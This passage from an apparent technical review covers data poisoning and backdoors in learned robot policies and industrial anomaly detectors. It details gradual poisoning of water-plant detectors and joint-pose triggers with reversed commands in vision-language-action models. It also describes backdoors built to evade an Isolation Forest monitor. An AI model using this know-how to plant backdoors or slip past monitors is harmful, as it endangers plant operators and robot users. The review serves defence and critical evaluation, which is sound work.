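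The experiments did not include robots or any defence. The attacker altered the labels and left the images intact. On a robot, this would correspond to pairing a correct camera image with a false encoder reading. The theory assumes that successive samples are independent, but a robot's successive readings are usually very similar.

### Gradual poisoning of detectors in water plants

Learned models that monitor many sensors at once can follow a drift, as the running average does. The experiments on these models involve industrial plants, mainly for water treatment and distribution, rather than robots.

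In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal operation, the network reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. The plant periodically retrains the detector on new readings that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants to report a badly wrong level later, so that the tank overflows or runs dry unnoticed.

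One of their two algorithms moves the false signal as far towards the planned attack as it can without setting off the alarm, lets the detector retrain, and repeats. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how a change in the poison would alter the trained detector. They tested both on seven attacks based on recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research. The table gives the number of attacks that went undetected after poisoning and the number of poisoned stretches of signal that each needed.

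| Readings the detector examines together | Step-by-step algorithm | Backward calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 (1 to 11 stretches) | 6 of 7 (1 stretch) |
| 10 | 6 of 7 (1 to 31) | 5 of 7 (1 to 9) |
| 20 | 6 of 7 (4 to 35) | 5 of 7 (5 to 21) |
| 30 | 6 of 7 (5 to 39) | 4 of 7 (9 to 11) |

A longer sequence makes the attack harder because each false reading also has to fit more of the readings around it. In a separate test of ordinary detection, longer sequences reduced performance only slightly. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for sequences of 40.

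A lower alarm threshold also made poisoning harder, and Kravchik and colleagues could reduce theirs from 0.2 to 0.05 without false alarms on the SWaT data. A third defence runs two detectors with different sequence lengths in parallel. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned stretches to get past a detector with short sequences and 5 to get past one with longer sequences, but 62 to get past both. The clean training set was 10 stretches long, so the attacker would have had to falsify the sensor for more than six times that long.

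These defences slow the attacker down, just as a smaller update weight in the running average does. With unlimited time, the attack algorithms could make the detector accept almost any false signal. The only firm limit on total change came from the network's last layer, which could not output values beyond a fixed range.

The attack may work less well in a running plant. The attacker knew every detail of the detector, and Kravchik and colleagues inserted the false readings into old recordings, so the plant never reacted to them. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added a simulated chemical process in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* and noted that systems under active control are difficult to poison. Feedback may be part of the reason. As with the robot joint under integral action, the controller shifts the real level until the false reading looks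 normal, which undoes the drift that the attacker wants the detector to learn.

In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) could not get comparable results with the method on data from a different water network. They then returned to the original data and found that poison prepared for one attack hid another in 26 of 42 combinations. That is too unreliable for an attacker who can't predict the readings, but a defender can't assume that poison hides only one kind of attack.

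### Sudden contamination and backdoors

A detector retrained from stored logs can also learn an attack all at once, if someone mislabels part of an attack recording as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 types of detector on SWaT data. They either added attack readings to the normal training data or added random noise to normal readings. The poisoned samples were single time steps, equal in number to 1% to 10% of the clean data.

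The attack readings did far more harm than the noise. Detectors that assess a reading by its nearest neighbours or by the local density of the data degraded most, probably because a new attack reading then lies close to one already stored as normal. Detectors based on overall patterns, such as principal component analysis, were more stable. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict its robustness.

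The weakness of the neighbour-based detectors may be overstated. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the recording into training and test data by individual time steps, so a test reading could come from the same attack as a poisoned training reading, perhaps only a second later. The noise was also mild, with a standard deviation of 15% of each sensor's normal variation.

Walita and colleagues instead put a backdoor into an autoencoder, so that a trigger would hide any anomaly. The trigger is a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. They inserted it into 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training rows, each of which describes the whole network at one moment. They measured recall, the share of anomalous rows that the detector flags. On a test set of attack rows, the best backdoor reduced recall from 0.999 to an average of 0.522 over ten training runs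 with different random seeds. Across 14 separate attacks, mean recall fell from 0.58 to 0.19 in the best results, and the detector missed two of the attacks completely.

The backdoor was not as well hidden as it appears from accuracy alone. On the original test data, without the trigger, accuracy fell only from 0.936 to 0.919. Most of those rows are normal, however, so missed attacks have little effect on accuracy. Recall fell from 0.597 to 0.465, meaning the detector missed noticeably more attacks. Walita and colleagues tested the clean detector only on data without the trigger, so they did not check the third condition of Kiourti and colleagues, that a normally trained system should hardly react to the trigger.

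A simple defence could work against this type of trigger. Twelve pumps and valves with two states each have 4,096 possible combinations, and 4,008 of them never occurred in the clean data. A separate rule that allows only the other 88 would catch every such trigger, as long as an engineer draws up the list from clean records. It would also raise a false alarm for any legitimate combination missing from the list. The same rule could work for a robot's brakes, valves and gripper states, but not for a slow drift in a continuous reading.

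### Learning during use and across a fleet

A neural network can also keep learning after installation without newly labelled data. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the inputs it receives in use, for instance after a change in lighting. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this process to give a clean model a backdoor-like fault without access to its training. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites studies in which a few poisoned inputs substantially degraded such models, though those studies used standard benchmarks rather than robots.

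When several robots share what they learn, one robot's false data can reach the others. The closest evidence comes from federated reinforcement learning, in which a server combines the updates of separate agents. According to *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single malicious agent can distort the result if the server just averages the updates. The paper proposes a defence that divides the agents into groups, with a theoretical guarantee that holds if the number of malicious agents is less than half the number of groups.

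Poisoning can also spread through learning systems that have no central server. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) examines anomaly detection in a network of vehicles that exchange updates directly. False labels at some nodes gradually affected others several connections away. When the attacker flipped every label at the 70 most accurate nodes, average accuracy fell to 53%, about as good as guessing. The task was network security, so the result doesn't show how a shared driving or grasping policy would behave.

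A fleet can also make slow drift easier to resist. Kloft and Laskov show that if an attacker supplies a share ν of the readings and the monitor continues to accept the accurate ones, the expected shift of the average never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν)

times the alarm limit, however long the attack lasts. With a single compromised encoder, ν is 100% and there is no limit. But if twenty identical carriages share one running average and the attacker controls one of them, ν is 5% and the average moves by only about 0.1 mm. The attacker would have to control 18 of the 20 encoders to move it by 18 mm.

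If the average moves so far that the monitor starts to reject accurate readings, the attacker's share of the accepted readings will rise. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend restoring an earlier, safe state and pausing the updates when false alarms become too frequent. A shared average also requires the carriages to age at a similar rate. If one belt stretches much faster than the others, its robot will set off the alarm even without an attack.

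## Random corruption of recorded demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded commands. Correct demonstrations dilute the effect of false ones, much as accurate readings from the rest of a fleet dilute false readings from one robot's encoder. This dilution works well against errors in random directions but poorly against errors that all point the same way.

### Noise and bias in the commands

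Suppose a dataset contains 100 recordings of one situation in which the gripper should move to a certain point, and 10 of the recorded commands are off by 5 cm. A policy that minimises the squared error learns the mean of the commands. If all ten errors point left, the mean is off by

10 × 5/100 = 0.5 cm

If each error is equally likely to point left or right, they tend to cancel, and the typical remaining error is

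√10 × 5/100 ≈ 0.16 cm

With 10,000 recordings and 10% of the commands poisoned, random errors leave a remaining error of about 0.016 cm, while one-sided errors still leave 0.5 cm.

A policy trained on absolute instead of squared errors, as OpenVLA-OFT is, tends to learn the median command rather than the mean, as Gao and colleagues explain. If the correct commands have a standard deviation of 1 cm, ten large errors on one side among 100 commands move the median by only about 0.14 cm. This protection ends when more than half of the commands for a situation are false.

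A diffusion policy, which refines random noise step by step into a command, learns to reproduce the whole range of recorded commands. In the example, it would make the 5 cm error in about one attempt in ten, even if the errors were random in sign. Developers accept this because the mean command can be wrong even with clean data. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, the mean path hits the obstacle.

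Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, compared noise with bias on a simulated arm that picks up an object and lifts it to a target. Each state and each command in the 10,000 recorded pairs had a 20% chance of being false. When the errors clustered around +0.4 and −0.4 in the data's own units, the cloned policy succeeded 45% of the time. When they all clustered around +0.4, its success rate fell to 9%.

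Even the balanced errors greatly reduced performance, since the same policy reached 89% after Chen and colleagues repaired the data. One likely reason is that 10,000 pairs spread over a whole task include few recordings of any one situation, so the errors cancel poorly. The errors harmed the diffusion policy more than cloning. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, it succeeded in 26% of trials, compared with 44% for cloning.

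### Noise in the readings

Random errors in the sensor readings don't cancel in the same way, because the readings are the policy's input. Take a demonstrator who returns a joint to zero with the command u = −Kx. If the logger adds random noise to the position x, least squares gives the gain

K·v/(v + s²)

where v is the variance of the true positions and s² that of the noise. The policy reacts too weakly, however large the dataset. The effect is tiny for small noise. If its standard deviation is 5% of that of the positions, the gain falls by only 0.25%, but if the two are equal, the gain halves.

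### Four kinds of contamination

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, tested four kinds of corruption on recordings of four simulated robots that run, walk or hop: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. They corrupted 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the episodes. They repeated the training with five random seeds and ran each policy 50 times in a clean simulation.

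| Contamination | How they generated it | Reported effect on ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Reversed the sign of every positive reward | Smaller than on methods that learn from rewards |
| States | Added Gaussian noise of 0.05 times each feature's standard deviation | Walker2d's return fell from about 6,500 to 4,500 |
| Transitions | Shuffled the recorded next states in the later part of the episode | Loss of 40% to 50% with every episode corrupted |
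| Actions | Added Gaussian noise of 0.8 times the typical range of commands, then clipped the result | HalfCheetah's return fell to about 2,500 |

The study also included two offline reinforcement learning methods, BCQ and BRAC, which use a fixed set of recordings to learn which commands lead to high rewards. Both did worse than cloning in HalfCheetah under action noise. BRAC failed in Walker2d when only 40% of the episodes had noisy states, and with reversed rewards its return (the total reward in a run) dropped below −1,000 in Ant and Walker2d. BCQ lost 60% of its performance under heavy transition poisoning.

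Pandian and Baheri summarise the decline of ordinary cloning as

performance kept ≈ 1 − 0.8α

where α is the share of corrupted episodes. Their other figures don't fit this well. The formula reaches 50% at α = 0.63, but they put that point at about 0.4. With every episode corrupted, it gives 20%, while Walker2d kept about 69% under state noise.

The transition result is also odd, because cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so corrupting them should have no effect. In an earlier test in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), cloning scored exactly the same with corrupted rewards as with corrupted next states. The loss of 40% to 50% suggests that the shuffling also changed which states were paired with which commands.

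### Why action noise did the most harm

Pandian and Baheri found action poisoning the most damaging of the four, but they also made it by far the largest. If commands are spread evenly between −1 and 1, noise of 0.8 times that range is about 2.8 times their standard deviation. The state noise was 0.05 times the standard deviation of the states, so the action noise was about 55 times as large relative to the standard deviation.

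Clipping also turns the action noise into a bias. A command of 1 can't be recorded as anything higher, so the noise can only lower it. With the same range, a command of 1 is recorded as 0.44 on average, and a command of 0.5 as 0.23. If every episode were corrupted, a policy that learns the mean would move at less than half strength, and more data would not correct the bias.

The ranking changes when the corruption is the same size for every element. Yang and colleagues altered 30% of the recorded time steps with random noise of up to one standard deviation, whichever element they corrupted. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the same rate and size. Both studies tested IQL, an offline method that copies recorded commands but gives more weight to those it expects to lead to higher reward. Yang and colleagues designed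 RIQL, a version of IQL, to withstand corruption. The table shows scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, where 100 is expert performance and 0 is random movement. The 2023 columns come from Yang and colleagues, and the 2025 columns come from the first, offline stage of He and colleagues' experiments.

| Corrupted element | Cloning, 2023 | IQL, 2023 | IQL, 2025 | RIQL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
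| Observations | 21.5 | 33.5 | 35.3 | 43.4 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 63.3 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 66.1 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 18.6 | 17.6 | 55.5 |

Corrupted actions did the least harm in every column. The differences for cloning are too small to mean much, and its scores are low throughout because it copied recordings of mixed quality. Pandian and Baheri's ranking therefore seems to follow largely from the sizes they chose. Xu and Chen (2025) likewise report in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that even robust algorithms fail when observations, or several elements at once, are corrupted.

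When an attacker chooses the errors, corrupting actions does more harm than corrupting observations. Yang and colleagues also used a trained network that predicts future rewards to find the most harmful alterations, at the same rate and size as the random ones. Switching from random to chosen errors lowered cloning's average score from 25.7 to 11.6 when actions were corrupted. With corrupted observations, the score rose slightly, from 21.5 to 22.9, probably by chance. The chosen action errors all push towards bad commands, so averaging can't cancel them.

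The best algorithm can also depend on the poison rate. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) describes tests with 20%, 30% and 40% of the actions replaced by random ones. On a maze task, the existing method ReBRAC did better than the paper's new method at 20% and 30%, but the new method did better at 40%.

### Weights from trusted data

The defence that Pandian and Baheri propose reduces the influence of suspicious episodes without requiring the engineer to know how they were corrupted:

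1. The engineer sets aside a small number of verified episodes, for instance from a supervised first run of the robot.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish these trusted episodes from the main dataset. It sees equal numbers of both and gives each episode a score d between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the episode resembles the trusted ones.
3. The ratio d/(1 − d) estimates how much more common such an episode is in clean data than in the main dataset. Limited to between 0.001 and 2, it becomes the episode's weight w.
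4. The policy learns from the main dataset by minimising −Σ wᵢ Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ), which is ordinary cloning with each episode multiplied by its weight.

If 20% of the main dataset is corrupted and the classifier is perfect, each clean episode gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, because clean episodes make up all of the trusted set but only 80% of the main dataset. Corrupted episodes never occur in the trusted set, so they get the minimum weight of 0.001 and have almost no effect.

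In the experiments, the method kept more than 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of the episodes corrupted. It beat the best of the three competing methods in 93% of the settings. With mild state contamination in Ant and HalfCheetah, it did 3% to 7% worse than the best of them, perhaps because errors in the weights hurt performance more than the weighting helped.

Pandian and Baheri also prove a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted error on the main dataset differs from the policy's true error on clean data by at most

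2C·R + B√(2C² log(2/δ)/N) + B(1 + C)²·D + B·E

Here C is the upper limit on the weights, N is the number of episodes, and B is the largest possible error on one episode. R measures how easily the policy can fit pure noise, D is the classifier's average error, and E is the distortion from limiting the weights.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the contamination rate α as long as E is zero. For E to be zero, the upper limit on the weights, C, must be at least 1/(1 − α), the ideal weight of a clean episode. The experiments set C to 2, which is high enough only for contamination of up to 50%. At 80%, C would have to be 5, which would raise the factor on the classifier's error from 9 to 36. The lower limit of 0.001 also adds a small distortion. Contamination above 50% need not ruin the policy, though, because with a perfect classifier every clean episode would still have 2,000 times the weight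 of a corrupted one.

The weighted policy reportedly kept a return of more than 10,000 in HalfCheetah even at 100% contamination, with noise on the commands of every episode. Weighting alone can't explain this, because there were no clean episodes left to favour, and Pandian and Baheri state that the trusted episodes only guide the weights and don't train the policy. The trusted set was also fairly large, at 20% of the expert episodes, and none of the other methods could use it. The study doesn't include a comparison with ordinary cloning on the trusted episodes alone, which would have been useful.

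### Small or unrepresentative trusted sets

The classifier measures resemblance to the trusted episodes rather than correctness. If an engineer verifies ten demonstrations that all have the cup on the left of the table, correct demonstrations with the cup on the right get low scores, and the policy may never learn to reach there. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) describes the same weakness in methods that compare demonstrations with expert data and give low weights to good demonstrations that differ from it. A trusted set recorded with a faulty encoder is worse, because the classifier then gives higher scores to episodes with the same fault.

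If the trusted set is very small, the classifier can memorise its episodes. It then treats all other episodes as untrusted, so the weights no longer separate clean episodes from corrupted ones. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) notes that classifiers used for this purpose overfit easily.

Pandian and Kshetri (2026), in *dataRLsec*, acknowledge that the method needs a reliable and representative trusted set, and they expect it to have difficulty with finely crafted attacks. They add a check that compares the trusted set with a stored hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. But if no hash exists yet, the program computes one from the current data, so any poison already there would pass the check. Later sections cover triggered attacks on cloned policies, such as those by Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks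 on Behavioral Cloning Policies*.

### Repairing the data instead

Chen and colleagues assume that at least half of the data are clean, so they don't need a trusted set. Their method ranks states and commands separately by how unusual they are and treats the more ordinary half of each as trusted. Diffusion models trained on the trusted pairs then reconstruct a doubtful command from its state, or a doubtful state from its command. This raised the success rate from 44% to 91% under Gaussian noise, and from 9% to 76% when the errors were all shifted by +0.4. It didn't help against uniform noise, which spreads the false values so evenly that none stands out.

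The method performed worse than cloning without any defence when it treated too little of the data as reliable. Its success rate was 33% when it treated 40% of the data as reliable and 3% at 30%, compared with 44% for undefended cloning. The method discards a state-command pair if both parts are marked as unreliable, and at the 30% setting it discarded half the dataset.

In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed exactly the samples they had corrupted, as a perfect filter would, but the offline methods didn't fully regain their performance, especially when data were scarce. The researchers attribute this to missing steps in the sequences. Their diffusion method repairs the corrupted samples instead of removing them, and it brought performance close to that on clean data.

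Neither repair method was designed for smooth, competent demonstrations of the wrong task. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, trained a simulated arm to sort red and blue blocks into two bins, using 50 correct demonstrations and 200 with the bins swapped. The policy sorted 61% of the blocks correctly when trained on the correct demonstrations alone. Adding the swapped ones reduced this to 23%, even though the correct ones had 90% of the weight in training.

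Wei and colleagues got 93% by using the swapped demonstrations for only part of the training. A diffusion policy settles the overall plan while the command is still very noisy, then refines the movement towards the end. They used the swapped demonstrations to train only the refinement, because at that stage the demonstrations show how to grasp and place a block but have little influence on the choice of bin. The engineer has to know which demonstrations to distrust, and the method doesn't yet handle errors in camera images or joint readings.

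## Joint positions as a hidden trigger in a robot arm

Random errors in demonstrations make a policy worse overall. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead poisoned a tenth of the demonstrations so that the robot would fail only when its arm started from a slightly unusual pose. The trigger is the set of joint angles that the encoders report at the start of the task, so an attacker doesn't have to put an object in front of the camera.

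The attacker alters the demonstrations that a customer uses to fine-tune a pretrained model, without needing access to the model or its training. Publishing the altered dataset online also works. Someone must then put the arm into the trigger pose. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, who already resets joints during routine calibration. Simpler sabotage, such as loosening a joint, would leave a fault that an inspector could find. The backdoor leaves the hardware sound, and the failures stop when the arm starts from its usual pose.

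### Why joint readings make a steady trigger

A camera trigger looks different whenever the light, the viewpoint or the background changes. Six joint angles are the same in any room.

Policies also rely heavily on joint readings. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π₀ to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. A version without the arm's position as an input succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. The original policy had largely memorised which movement follows each position, and a backdoor depends on this kind of association.

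Such an association can also arise by accident. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained a simulated humanoid to pick up an apple. In their first dataset, the starting pose depended on where the apple was, and the policy tended to choose a hand based on the pose instead of locating the apple visually. Even after they broke this link in the data, one pose still made the robot reach with its right hand in 7 of 8 attempts. When they replaced two of that pose's joint angles with those of a similar pose, the robot used its right hand in 0 of 4 attempts. Giving the similar pose the first pose's two angles raised its right-hand reaches from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7.

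### Choosing the pose

A large shift in the starting pose is easy for the policy to learn but looks strange, while a tiny one may be too hard to tell from normal variation. Guo and colleagues look for a compromise with a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate shifts, keeps the best, and combines and varies them to make the next set. A substitute model stands in for the victim's. The score adds up three costs:

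- the substitute's error in producing the attacker's commands from the shifted pose
- its error in producing the correct commands from the normal pose
- a penalty for the size of the shift.

The penalty is zero below a set threshold, so the search has no reason to make an acceptable shift any smaller.

The poisoning itself seems to matter more than the careful search for poses. That search found poses with an attack success rate of 88% to 92%, while a plain grid search reached 80% to 85% and took about three times as much computing time. The choice of substitute model made almost no difference.

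### Reversed commands and random ones

In the poisoned episodes, Guo and colleagues replace the joint state with the trigger and each command a with its opposite, −a. Earlier attacks often used random commands. The two versions differed clearly on SmolVLA, across five tasks:

| Commands in the poisoned episodes | Success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% to 79% | 68% to 76% |
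| Reversed | 90% to 92% | 89% to 92% |

Guo and colleagues explain that random commands vary so much that the model treats them as outliers. A simple calculation shows another advantage of reversal. Suppose the policy has learned the trigger only partly and mixes the correct command with the poisoned one, giving the poisoned one a weight of w. With reversed commands the result is

(1 − w)a + w(−a) = (1 − 2w)a

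Random commands centred on zero reduce the average command to (1 − w)a. At w = 0.5, reversal stops the arm, while random commands leave it moving in the right direction at half speed, so it may still finish the task. SmolVLA can reproduce both the average and the spread of the random commands, but the random errors still partly cancel over many steps.

Random commands also do more harm when the trigger is absent. Nothing in the image or the joint readings predicts them, so training keeps adjusting the network to fit noise.

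### Trials on a real arm

Guo and colleagues tested five models on an SO-101 arm. They call all of them VLAs, although two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are smaller policies that normally take no written instruction. The tasks were putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. Each task had 100 recorded episodes of 30 seconds, ten of which were poisoned. Each model then ran 100 trials per task.

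The table shows averages over the five tasks. BadVLA and TrojanRobot are earlier attacks with camera triggers.

| Model | Success rate, clean data | Success rate, poisoned data | Attack success rate, joint trigger | Attack success rate, BadVLA | Attack success rate, TrojanRobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 83% | 81% | 96% | 64% | 52% |
| Diffusion Policy | 88% | 87% | 92% | 70% | 61% |
| SmolVLA | 91% | 89% | 91% | 65% | 49% |
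| π₀ | 98% | 96% | 95% | 72% | 66% |
| OpenVLA | 93% | 92% | 94% | 67% | 54% |

For SmolVLA on the block task, the attack success rate was 91.7%, and the task success rate fell from 91.0% to 87.8%. With 100 trials, chance alone can move such figures by about 5 points, so this drop by itself is weak evidence that the poison harms performance. But the task success rate fell in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task, so the poison probably does lower it slightly. Results from 100 pass-or-fail trials should be whole percentages, so these figures may be averages over several sets of trials.

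Guo and colleagues also varied the poison rate on SmolVLA. Poisoning 10% of the episodes was enough to raise the attack success rate above 90%, and higher rates began to reduce normal performance.

### No clear lead in simulation

In the LIBERO simulator, the joint trigger lost its advantage. Its attack success rate averaged 82% over 20 combinations of model and task group, compared with 82% for BadVLA and 79% for TrojanRobot, and it was the highest of the three in only eight combinations. This fits the explanation that the advantage comes from joint readings being steadier than an object's appearance, since a simulated object looks much the same every time.

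Two of the simulation results make no sense as reported, because they imply that the poisoned models failed less often with the trigger than without it. On the long tasks, the poisoned ACT model succeeded in 48.3% of trials without the trigger, so it failed in 51.7%. Its attack success rate, which should be the share of failures with the trigger, was 45.7%. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 53.9% of trials without the trigger, so it failed in 46.1%, and its attack success rate was 43.2%.

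### Failures that need no poison

Guo and colleagues count any failure as a successful attack, but they report unpoisoned models' success rates only from the normal pose, not from the shifted one.

The omission matters because many clean models fail when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly shifted the starting joint angles of a simulated arm by 0.1 to 0.5 (about 6° to 29° if the unit is the radian). *ΔWAM* (2026) lists results for newer models on the same benchmark.

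| Unpoisoned model | Success from the usual pose | Success from shifted poses | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% | *LIBERO-Plus* |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 6.6% | *LIBERO-Plus* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | *LIBERO-Plus* |
| π₀, second run | 91.3% | 40.8% | *ΔWAM* |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% | 77.5% | *ΔWAM* |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 89.7% | *ΔWAM* |

A backdoor that did nothing would have scored 93% on the first π₀ model by the any-failure measure, close to the 95% that Guo and colleagues report for π₀. The comparison is loose because they show their trigger pose in pictures but don't give the shift in degrees, and their shift may be much smaller. The right baseline also depends on the model and the pose. One of Jung and Park's unpoisoned policies succeeded in 10% to 80% of trials, depending on which of 17 poses it started from.

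Guo and colleagues describe all five models as reading the joint angles, but Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) point out in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* that OpenVLA has no direct input for them. If Guo and colleagues used the standard OpenVLA and edited only the joint angles and commands in the data, the model could not have learned the trigger. The 94% would then have to come from the arm's unfamiliar position in the camera image.

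It is also unclear how long the trigger stays in the other models' input. Guo and colleagues say in one place that the policy receives the current joint angles and in another that it receives the starting angles throughout. If it receives the current angles, the trigger disappears as soon as the arm moves. The attack could still work, because a few reversed commands at the start can take the arm into states that the demonstrations never covered.

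Some of the results suggest a learned response. For SmolVLA, comparing random and reversed commands gives a rough limit on the failures that the pose alone could cause. If both versions used the same pose, the pose and the random poison together caused failure in at most 76% of trials. The pose alone should cause no more than that, so reversal accounts for at least 16 to 21 percentage points of the failure rate, depending on the task.

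Better evidence comes from using the same method harmlessly, to watermark datasets. The owner of a dataset adds poisoned episodes before publishing it. To check whether someone has trained a model on the data, the owner starts the robot from several candidate poses, only one of which is the secret trigger, and ranks them by how closely the robot's behaviour matches the planted response. Across five datasets, the trigger ranked first 97.3% of the time. General weakness in unfamiliar poses would not easily produce this result, because it should affect the other candidates too. Guo and colleagues did not report the same test on models trained on other data, and an owner would need that comparison in a dispute.

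### The reproduction by Syeda and Elmahallawy

Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced the attack on SmolVLA with two datasets from the SO-100, the SO-101's predecessor. They poisoned 20% of the episodes, twice the original rate. The attack success rate was 86% for sorting cubes and 74% for picking up and placing a brick.

These figures are lower than the original ones but more informative. A trial counted as a success for the attacker only if the first predicted command was close to a specific wrong command. Without the trigger, the poisoned model matched that command in only about 1% of cases, so a policy that was merely confused would be unlikely to match it as often as these figures show.

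The test used 100 recorded frames rather than a moving robot. Syeda and Elmahallawy also supplied the shifted joint angles at every time step, regardless of the arm's actual position. This resembles falsified encoder readings more than an arm that starts in an unusual pose. The reproduction shows that SmolVLA can learn a joint trigger, but not how often a technician could use it to make a real arm fail.

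### Why image-based defences did not help

Guo and colleagues tried three defences developed for image and language models. One was image compression, which is meant to destroy small visual triggers. At 50% image quality, the attack success rate was still 86%, because compression doesn't change the joint readings. Another, Semantic Shield, directs the model's visual attention to meaningful parts of the image during training. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

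Pruning removes neurons that may carry the backdoor, regardless of the type of input that triggers it. Guo and colleagues pruned up to 10% of the neurons, choosing those with large weights, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% while normal performance declined. The original method, published in 2018, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the network, so it might reduce normal performance less. It might still fail to remove this backdoor, since a reversed command probably depends on many of the same neurons as the correct one.

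The any-failure measure also makes defences look worse than they are, because it counts failures caused by the defence in triggered trials as successes for the attacker. Both compression and pruning made the robot fail more often without the trigger.

STRIP, another image-based test, failed in the reproduction. It overlays other images on the camera image and raises an alarm if the model's output varies much less than usual, as it would if a trigger forced one fixed answer. Reversed commands, however, change with the scene just as correct ones do. On the sorting task their variance was 93% of normal, well above the 50% level below which STRIP raises an alarm.

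### Checks on the recordings

A simple program could detect the poisoned recordings by comparing each command with the movement that follows it. Suppose a joint turns from 20° to 50° during a demonstration. If the attacker has reversed the commands, the log shows the joint angle increasing after each command to decrease it.

Plotting the starting angles can also reveal poisoned episodes. If ten episodes out of 100 begin with exactly the same six unusual angles, they will stand out, because a person rarely returns an arm to precisely the same pose. An attacker can avoid this by adding the shift to each episode's own starting angles, as Syeda and Elmahallawy do.

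The video offers a third check, since an edited joint angle no longer matches the arm in the picture. *ViSTR-GP* used this comparison to detect replayed encoder readings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses the joint readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with where the model's visual features place it. The method is designed to defend against misleading patches placed in the camera's view and assumes that the joint readings are correct, but a false reading should produce the same kind of mismatch. A very small shift might escape detection, because the method locates the arm only to within the image patches that the model processes.

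An attacker could pass all three checks by recording real demonstrations from varied unusual poses in which the arm actually moves the wrong way, but anyone who watched the videos would see the robot fail the task.

### Checks on the working robot

Comparing images with joint readings doesn't reveal the trigger when a technician has physically moved the arm to the trigger pose, because the images and readings then agree. A better precaution is to have the software move the arm to a fixed reference pose before each task. This removes the trigger as long as the technician can't change the stored reference. It doesn't protect against encoder readings falsified afterwards or triggers that arise during movement. *StepTrigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in legged robots that responds to pressure and contact readings from the ground.

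Monitoring the commands doesn't depend on where the trigger comes from. The reproduction used an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that learns what normal commands look like and flags unusual ones. It caught 98% of the triggered commands on the sorting task and 96% on the other, but it also flagged about 10% of normal commands. SmolVLA predicts 50 commands at a time, so a robot that carries out each full sequence at 30 commands per second would have a false alarm about every 17 seconds. An engineer would have to require several alarms in a row before stopping the arm.

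Syeda and Elmahallawy then designed backdoors to get past this detector. Two of them respond to the joint trigger only if the instruction also contains a code word, and a second word switches them off. One also needs a pattern in the camera image. Their attack success rates were 63% to 71%, and the Isolation Forest flagged only 1% to 18% of the inputs. But another test in the same study found a very large difference between normal and triggered commands, so the low detection rates may partly come from measurements taken while the backdoors were switched off.

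*TMT* (2026) monitors the model's internal signals instead of its commands. After learning from normal runs, it detected 74% to 100% of triggered runs across three attacks, on tasks it had not seen before. Those attacks used camera and word triggers, so it is unknown how well the method detects joint triggers. An unfamiliar but harmless pose might also cause a false alarm.

Engineers can look for a joint trigger before the robot starts work by feeding the policy recorded images paired with many different joint angles. A clean policy may give poor commands for an unfamiliar pose, but it should rarely give the exact opposite of the correct ones. The number of poses is the main obstacle, since five values for each of six joints already make 15,625 combinations.

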